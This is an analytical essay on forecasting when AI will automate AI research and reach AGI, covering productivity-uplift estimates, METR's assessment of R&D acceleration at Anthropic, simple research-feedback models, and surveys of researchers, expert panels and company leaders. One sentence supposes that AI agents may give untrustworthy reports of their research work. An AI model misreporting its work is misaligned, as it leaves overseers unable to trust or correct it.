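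In a METR experiment, AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. The extra work attributed to AI (uplift − 1) had therefore grown twelvefold, or doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above its long-run trend, and then to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. If employees always exaggerate the extra work by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting uplift is too high and the forecast date is too early.

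Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey figure would mean Anthropic is indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI tools but technical employees who each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

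Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for AC from horizons, uplift and revenue. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, so the agreement is some evidence for the date. But it is weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters would be, because all three sets of guesses came from one person with one general view of AI progress.

### A model with eight parameters

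The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR has eight and leaves out the features that produce the fastest progress. Horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates the last sliver of research, and research taste isn't a separate skill. Two equations describe the model:

growth in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

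S is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is human labor, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labor and compute contribute, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v determines how quickly automation increases with effective compute, and σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses to fit time horizons.

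Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026, and that efficiency was then rising fivefold a year. Going from 50% to 73% automation would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He also assumed that the human workforce would double and computing power would grow 2.6-fold each year until 2029. In the median simulation, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

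Automating 99% of the work multiplies effective human labor by a hundred. But Kwa gave labor only 12–35% of the total weight, and at an exponent of 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labor raises research output just 2.5-fold. Most of the growth in his model comes from buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, his ranges for α and β would almost always make progress slow down. Even so, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

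A forecaster can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still expect nearly complete automation of AI research in the early 2030s, as long as spending on chips keeps growing. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong conclusion from a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up, and the model can't be tested on past data because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

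### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these models needed an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, which forecasters had mostly guessed. METR published a better estimate on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. The team didn't use those models itself.

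Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team wasn't unanimous.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

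Including unreleased models affected this result and made it harder to explain as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the trend. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue for that explanation from the public models alone.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure is relevant to any forecast that extends Anthropic's doubled pace to the whole industry.

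The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A new training method can also raise the pace without AI doing any research, as reasoning models apparently did in the earlier speed-up that Epoch AI found.

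Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for the 80% guess and its analysis of bottlenecks, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the analysis's conclusion that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark trend, but they have to take METR's word on the cause and the bottlenecks, which matter more to a forecast of what happens next.

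METR found that Anthropic's public statements had been on the cautious side. In August the company had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

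### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubled pace to the labor behind it. Capabilities improve because of more training compute and better algorithms. Since compute growth hadn't accelerated, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.

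Ho and colleagues' figures give a similar result. If the total improvement doubles from 0.55 points a year to 1.1 and compute still contributes 0.25, algorithms have to contribute 0.85 instead of 0.3, or 2.8 times as much.

Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this factor because METR's estimates are uncertain. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Several months at the faster pace also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of roughly 10x. This is equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day, which is far more useful than hiring nine extra people per researcher.

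In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally. At the top of Kwa's range, where labor has an exponent of about 0.35, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold takes 14 times the labor. With an exponent of 0.2, it takes nearly 100 times the labor, which hardly anyone would believe. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, labor probably matters more than Kwa assumed, which would make the loop stronger than in his model. If Kwa's range is right, something other than AI probably contributed more than METR guessed.

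Cotra also extrapolates the acceleration forward. Faster research produces better models, which speed up the researchers again, and if this kept compounding, it would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but considers METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026). The company also found that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *When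 AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

OpenAI has also found that its agents are much better at some research tasks than others. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which the company published in November 2026, estimates that the agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

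The 46% figure covers only tasks that somebody chose to give an agent, and people have to find and repair the failures, so putting it into Amdahl's law does not show that research goes 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The tasks are also short. Naam calculates that the AI 2027 scenario gives models an 80% horizon 111 times as long as OpenAI's figures imply and 114 times as long as Google's imply.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, though, The News International quoted Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

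The two Google statements are hard to reconcile unless the change came in the weeks between them or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard. The October report at least shows that a company can automate most of its coding without its models improving any faster. A forecaster who uses coding uplift to measure research speed should therefore explain why Anthropic would be different.

### The revision of November 2026

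Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, it had sped up progress by about 1.7x, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected it in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%.

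They used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Extend employees' estimates of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Employees may exaggerate |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
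| Extend the growth in uplift gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on when the speed-up began |
| Davidson's simple model of the loop | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes a software-only singularity |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Relies on runs the model had considered unlikely |

Most of the dates fall within a year of each other, but nearly all the methods use Anthropic's data, directly or through METR. If Anthropic's index exaggerates recent progress, most of these dates are too early.

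The last method is the most detailed and the most questionable. The forecasters ran the AI Futures Model with many combinations of parameters and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the forecast date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland and colleagues admit this and have several hypotheses but no firm explanation for what went wrong.

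When a measurement surprises a forecaster, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. For example, suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it were much smaller. After METR reports a doubling, the forecaster should raise the chance of the large speed-up from 4% to 20% (0.024 ÷ 0.12), which is still far from certain.

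Lifland and colleagues instead mostly blame their model. That may well be right, since METR saw real data and the model was largely built from guesses. If so, it is odd to keep using the same model, restricted to what had been its least likely runs, to predict when later events will happen. The simpler extrapolations, which mostly give the second half of 2027 or mid-2028, seem a better guide.

### Early automation without an explosion

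AI could soon fully automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had expected, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realized. He thinks they are only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

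He divides the loop into three links. Better models have to supply more research labor, more labor has to produce more total research effort, and more effort has to produce better models. The recent data support the first link most, since a moderate rise in capability was followed by a big rise in the amount of work AI could do.

A shortage of chips would show up in the link from labor to research effort. Some economists have argued that extra labor is nearly useless unless compute grows just as fast. Davidson thinks the doubled pace rules this out, because labor accelerated while compute didn't. But chips could still become the limit later, when AI labor has grown much further, a possibility he had always found more plausible. A company with a fixed amount of compute might also never discover which algorithms help only in larger training runs.

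He found slightly encouraging evidence on the link from effort to better models. Some of the recent progress came from advances, such as reinforcement learning, that turned out to be easier than expected. This explanation deserves more weight if one doubts that AI caused the acceleration, because something must have caused it.

Davidson concludes that full automation may or may not lead to an explosion, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. Even without one, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster. At three times the old pace, improvements that would have taken until 2036 could arrive by early 2030. A forecaster with a broad end state can therefore assume a speed-up between the old trend and an explosion.

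### From automated research to general competence

AC and SAR are milestones in one industry. To get from them to TED-AI or the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, a forecaster needs further assumptions about what automated researchers can do.

AI first has to take over the judgment in AI research as well as the coding. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project has suggested that sound reasoning and alignment could become the bottleneck. Even if agents code well, a company can't hand over its research to them if it doesn't trust their reports.

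The automated researchers would then have to build systems good at other kinds of work. In AI research, a computer can often score an experiment within hours. A lawyer may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and much of what an experienced manager knows isn't written down. Researchers who think ten times faster can't make a two-year clinical trial finish in ten weeks. But they might find methods that learn from far less feedback, or build simulations good enough to replace some of it. The AI Futures Model assumes something like this, since it treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland lists this among the model's limitations and guesses that modelling data separately would make its forecasts a bit later.

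The broader end states add further requirements. The institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, so a company's best system wouldn't qualify if the company kept it for internal research. High-level machine intelligence, read literally, also requires manufacturing robots.

These assumptions can matter as much as the date of SAR. Suppose two forecasters both give SAR a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and both think TED-AI can't come before it. One expects automated researchers to generalize quickly and gives TED-AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if SAR does, or 50% overall. The other thinks the automated researchers will have to wait for data from hospitals, courts and offices, and gives TED-AI a one-in-five chance under the same condition, or 15% overall.

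## Asking researchers, forecasters and company leaders

Many inputs to the models of AI research are matters of judgment, as is how quickly automated researchers would learn other kinds of work. Surveys collect dates directly from people instead of using models. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### From three answers to a curve

The research project AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to about 20,000 people, told them only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and offered to pay them for taking part. About 15% (2,778 people) took part. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 gave dates for high-level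 machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

Each forecast consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities form, where they saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half answered in the fixed-years form, where they saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and wrote the chance of reaching the milestone within each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw answers.

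| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said in 20 years, but people asked how likely it was within 20 years said only 30%. The two forms of the question gave closer answers for FAOL, with a 10% chance after 40 years in one and after 50 in the other. AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views. Perhaps people find it easier to write a probability of zero than a date 300 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

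Combining the answers requires a full curve for each person, so the survey team fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of lopsided curves, to each person's three points. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, but this made almost no difference to the combined result.

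The method of averaging matters much more. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities. If five people give a milestone a 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 95% chance by 2050, the mean is 32%, but the median is 5%. Real answers were about this uneven. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty, so few people gave an answer near the average. Averaging the dates instead wouldn't give a useful forecast, because a few people wrote such enormous numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

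Adamczewski preferred the median. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that both sets answer the same question, asked in two ways.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

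The middle row comes from Adamczewski's own run of the older method; Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the date for a 50% chance of FAOL. The same set of answers can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski doesn't claim that 2073 is the right one. He had "very low" confidence that the median improved on the mean and "moderate" confidence in pooling. If respondents saw HLMI and FAOL as different events, the pooled date isn't a forecast of either.

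Readers have mostly heard about 2047, the HLMI date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Giving a single year also hides how much the researchers disagree. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents gave full automation anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. The narrow band around the curve in Grace and colleagues' chart shows how precisely they know the *average* opinion, not how widely opinions vary. It would shrink as more people answered, even if no two of them agreed. The researchers may not realize how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

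### Why every occupation came 69 years after every task

HLMI is a very demanding milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stressed that it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. Even so, the researchers forecast FAOL 69 years after HLMI. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People who expected a war or a ban on AI could have allowed for it in their FAOL dates. This can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a 60% chance that disruption would prevent full automation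 until after 2051 (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5).

Respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. This is less convincing because two other results from the survey suggest that they didn't expect physical work to be the last to be automated. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22. And when they had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

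Many of the surveyed researchers expected work like their own to be among the last that machines could do, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be among the first.

Another possible cause is that respondents ignored the instruction to estimate when automation would be feasible and instead estimated when it would be adopted. This would be an easy mistake with occupations, because a person can imagine a machine that does a surgeon's tasks without imagining a hospital that employs no surgeons.

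The order of the questions probably mattered too. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. So they had just thought of a hard case when they reached the word "all". The HLMI question had no such prompt, so people may have read "every task" as something like "the great majority of tasks". If so, 2047 is a date for an easier milestone than the one in the definition. But one vivid example may also have made people too pessimistic about FAOL, and the survey provides no way to tell which happened.

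The dates can also move quickly. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between the last two surveys, the date for FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116, while the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year. Distant dates naturally move more than close ones, but the researchers seem to have revised their general outlook more than their view of any particular ability.

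The raw answers shifted more slowly, over a longer period. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 100 years in the 2016 survey, which put it in 2116. In 2023, the median among respondents who saw fixed probabilities was 70 years, which put it in 2093.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The survey is the newest in the series, but its answers are older than most of the evidence behind the 2027 forecasts.

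### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The eighth wave, which included the AGI question, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

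The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a forecast that includes the chance of no AGI this century.

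| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than the date people usually quote.

This calculation treats the group's medians as one person's answers, which they aren't. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 60% chance before 2100, with conditional medians of 2040, 2070 and 2050. The group's medians are 80% and 2050, but nobody gave both answers. The institute could get a better figure by working out each panelist's unconditional date and taking the median of those. Without the individual answers, 2057 is a reasonable approximation.

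The panel's other answers suggest that its AGI is a harder milestone than AI that transforms society. The institute asked experts to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that included "technology of the century", such as electricity, then "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and finally a level comparable to the rise of humans. On average, they gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, but the table shows only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable, but at least some experts must think that AI could matter as much as agriculture did before most of the panel would agree that it is AGI. The 2050 date for AGI is therefore probably the wrong milestone for deciding how long society has to prepare.

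The survey also closed before most of the evidence that moved other forecasts in the autumn appeared, so the panelists hadn't seen METR's assessment of Anthropic, its 27-hour time horizon or OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the 80% horizon was about 5.4 hours in November and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass eight hours around January 2027.

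It's hard to know how much this would change the panel's date for AGI. A panelist could accept that software agents are years ahead of schedule and still think that at least one occupation won't be automated before 2050. These panelists also seem to change their minds slowly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's importance both in mid-2025 and in this wave, 74% gave an answer within one level of their earlier one. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

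### Predicting what other panelists will say

The institute asks what the panel will think in the future because nobody has a better way to decide whether AGI has arrived. For a question in an earlier tournament, it relied on one person's judgment. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A panel depends less on one person's standards, but its members still have to predict who their colleagues will be in 2050 and how they will interpret the definition.

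Questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would say that the world in 2030 most closely resembled each one. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after criticism in which titotal, the physicist who had critiqued the AI 2027 timelines model, played an important part. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario fits best.

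The two statements can describe very different beliefs. One expert might be sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will say so, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%. But if asked for the chance that a *majority* would call progress rapid, the first would say zero and the second 23%.

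The wording "most closely resembled" also lets a panelist choose the rapid scenario when several of its achievements haven't happened, if the other two scenarios fit even worse. The answer therefore identifies the closest match and isn't a forecast that the described events will occur.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the error in reporting because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so the 80% is a probability. A forecaster who cares about the technology rather than the panel's opinion still has to adjust the date. They would subtract three years if they think a majority would take that long to recognize AGI, and add time if they think panelists would call a system AGI before it could do the last few occupations.

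### Anthropic's early 2027

Company leaders generally give much earlier dates. AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These predictions are hard to compare with survey results because each leader can use a different definition of AGI and none has to give a probability.

Anthropic made the most official forecast in its March 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, where it wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". It was using "powerful AI" in the sense Amodei had described. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the forecast was still roughly the company's view.

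In the autumn of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to turn this into something that people could check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers from Amodei's description that powerful AI could:

- do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people do it
- do virtually all the remote research work of most companies and laboratories in most scientific fields, given enough background
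- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do "any of these" by the start of July 2027. That wording is slightly ambiguous. An AI that could do AI research but not most office jobs would make the forecast wrong if powerful AI needs all three abilities, but perhaps not if it needs only one. He regards automating AI research as the minimum and the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait to judge it if a company kept its best system private.

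Anthropic also gave no probability. Some of its statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50%, while others suggest perhaps 25%. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50% and gave his own estimate as 6%, though he still thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years.

Waiting until mid-2027 to find out who was right would leave little time to act on the answer, so he also worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. He did this by compressing the AI 2027 scenario to 60% of its length, so that it started from the AI of late 2025 and ended in March 2027.

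| Date | Speed of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not needed | All or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not needed | All or virtually all AI research |
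| March 2027 | Not needed | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate the length of real engineering tasks that AI can complete inside a company. Half of METR's November figure is 13.5 hours, or less than two working days, which puts AI in November 2026 only a little past the March row. But Cotra inferred in November that Anthropic's researchers were working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, which is well beyond the September row. Both estimates could be roughly right, because METR measured public models and Cotra was making an inference about internal ones. Still, it would be strange for AI that struggles with a week's work to make researchers ten times as fast, so one of the estimates is probably well off.

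Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, mainly because it would require progress far faster than the trend. At the time, METR's trend implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The actual figure reached 27 hours in November, on a harder set of tasks. That is faster progress than he expected, but still less than double the 16 hours.

He also considered reasons why progress might beat the trend. Companies might learn to scale up reinforcement learning, time horizons might start growing faster than exponentially, or somebody might make a major algorithmic breakthrough, which he thought happened about once a decade. He was skeptical of all of these. He also doubted that AI would speed up its own development in time, because he expected a large speed-up only once AI was much more capable. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast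 makes the argument for such a speed-up look stronger than it did in 2025.

METR's finding may still not be strong enough to support Anthropic's forecast. The AI Futures Project accepted the finding, yet most of its methods give a date of July 2027 or later for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Anthropic's forecast is for powerful AI, which also has to be excellent at biology and writing. So even forecasters who expect AI research to be automated next year would not be surprised if Anthropic's forecast had not come true by Greenblatt's deadline.

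Anthropic gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving in time, and Greenblatt gives it 6%. If it arrives, Anthropic will have given that outcome more than eight times the probability Greenblatt did (50 ÷ 6). If it doesn't, Greenblatt will have given that outcome less than twice the probability Anthropic did (94 ÷ 50), so the result will be weaker evidence about the two forecasters. Greenblatt similarly warned that a 50% forecast has a substantial chance of being wrong even when the forecaster is well calibrated, but he still wanted Anthropic to admit the error and update if its prediction failed.

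### Selection, incentives and access

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts has some evidence against a large bias of this kind in its surveys. Its invitation hid the topic, and 95% of people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for that subject can't have dominated the results.

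One known bias instead made the forecast slightly later. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Choosing people by their publications probably also makes the forecast later, because AI companies now keep much of their most advanced work secret and staff who don't publish aren't invited.

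Researchers at the leading AI companies seem to think differently from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

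The split has several possible causes, and 25 interviews can't separate them. People who expect explosive progress have more reason to join a leading AI company. Once there, they own shares that are worth more if the technology succeeds, and they work with colleagues who expect it to. They also see models that the academics can't.

The usual objection to company leaders' forecasts is that the leaders have incentives to predict early dates. Anthropic put its date in a document that asked the government to adopt its recommendations, and officials have more reason to act quickly if powerful AI is two years away. A near date can also help attract investors and recruits. These incentives are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that the date is wrong. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders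 had recently been only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had underestimated progress.

Access to unreleased models can explain only part of the difference in dates. If a company's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones, an outsider who extends the public trend will be about six months late, which is small compared with the 23 years between Anthropic's forecast and the panel's median. Access makes a bigger difference if it shows insiders that the trend is changing. If the pace of progress doubled, a ten-year wait would become five years, and METR needed unreleased models to show that the recent acceleration at Anthropic was probably more than a single jump.

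A survey could test how much access to internal company data matters by showing the same data to academics and company researchers and asking both groups for new dates. If access is the main cause of their disagreement, the dates should move closer together. If the dates stay far apart, the cause is more likely to be selection, incentives or different definitions of AGI.

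## Scoring earlier forecasts

Nobody can yet score a company's AGI forecast of 2027 or an expert panel's forecast of 2050. But the same kinds of people have also forecast benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. Many of those forecasts have come due, and readers choosing between the two dates can use them to compare the groups' track records.

Even a detailed forecast may be only partly gradable. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviewed eight of the essay's main predictions. It rated three as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It listed the other four as still open or too early to grade.

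### AGI dates that have already passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In today's terms that is close to full automation of labor (FAOL), and in 1985 machines were nowhere near it.

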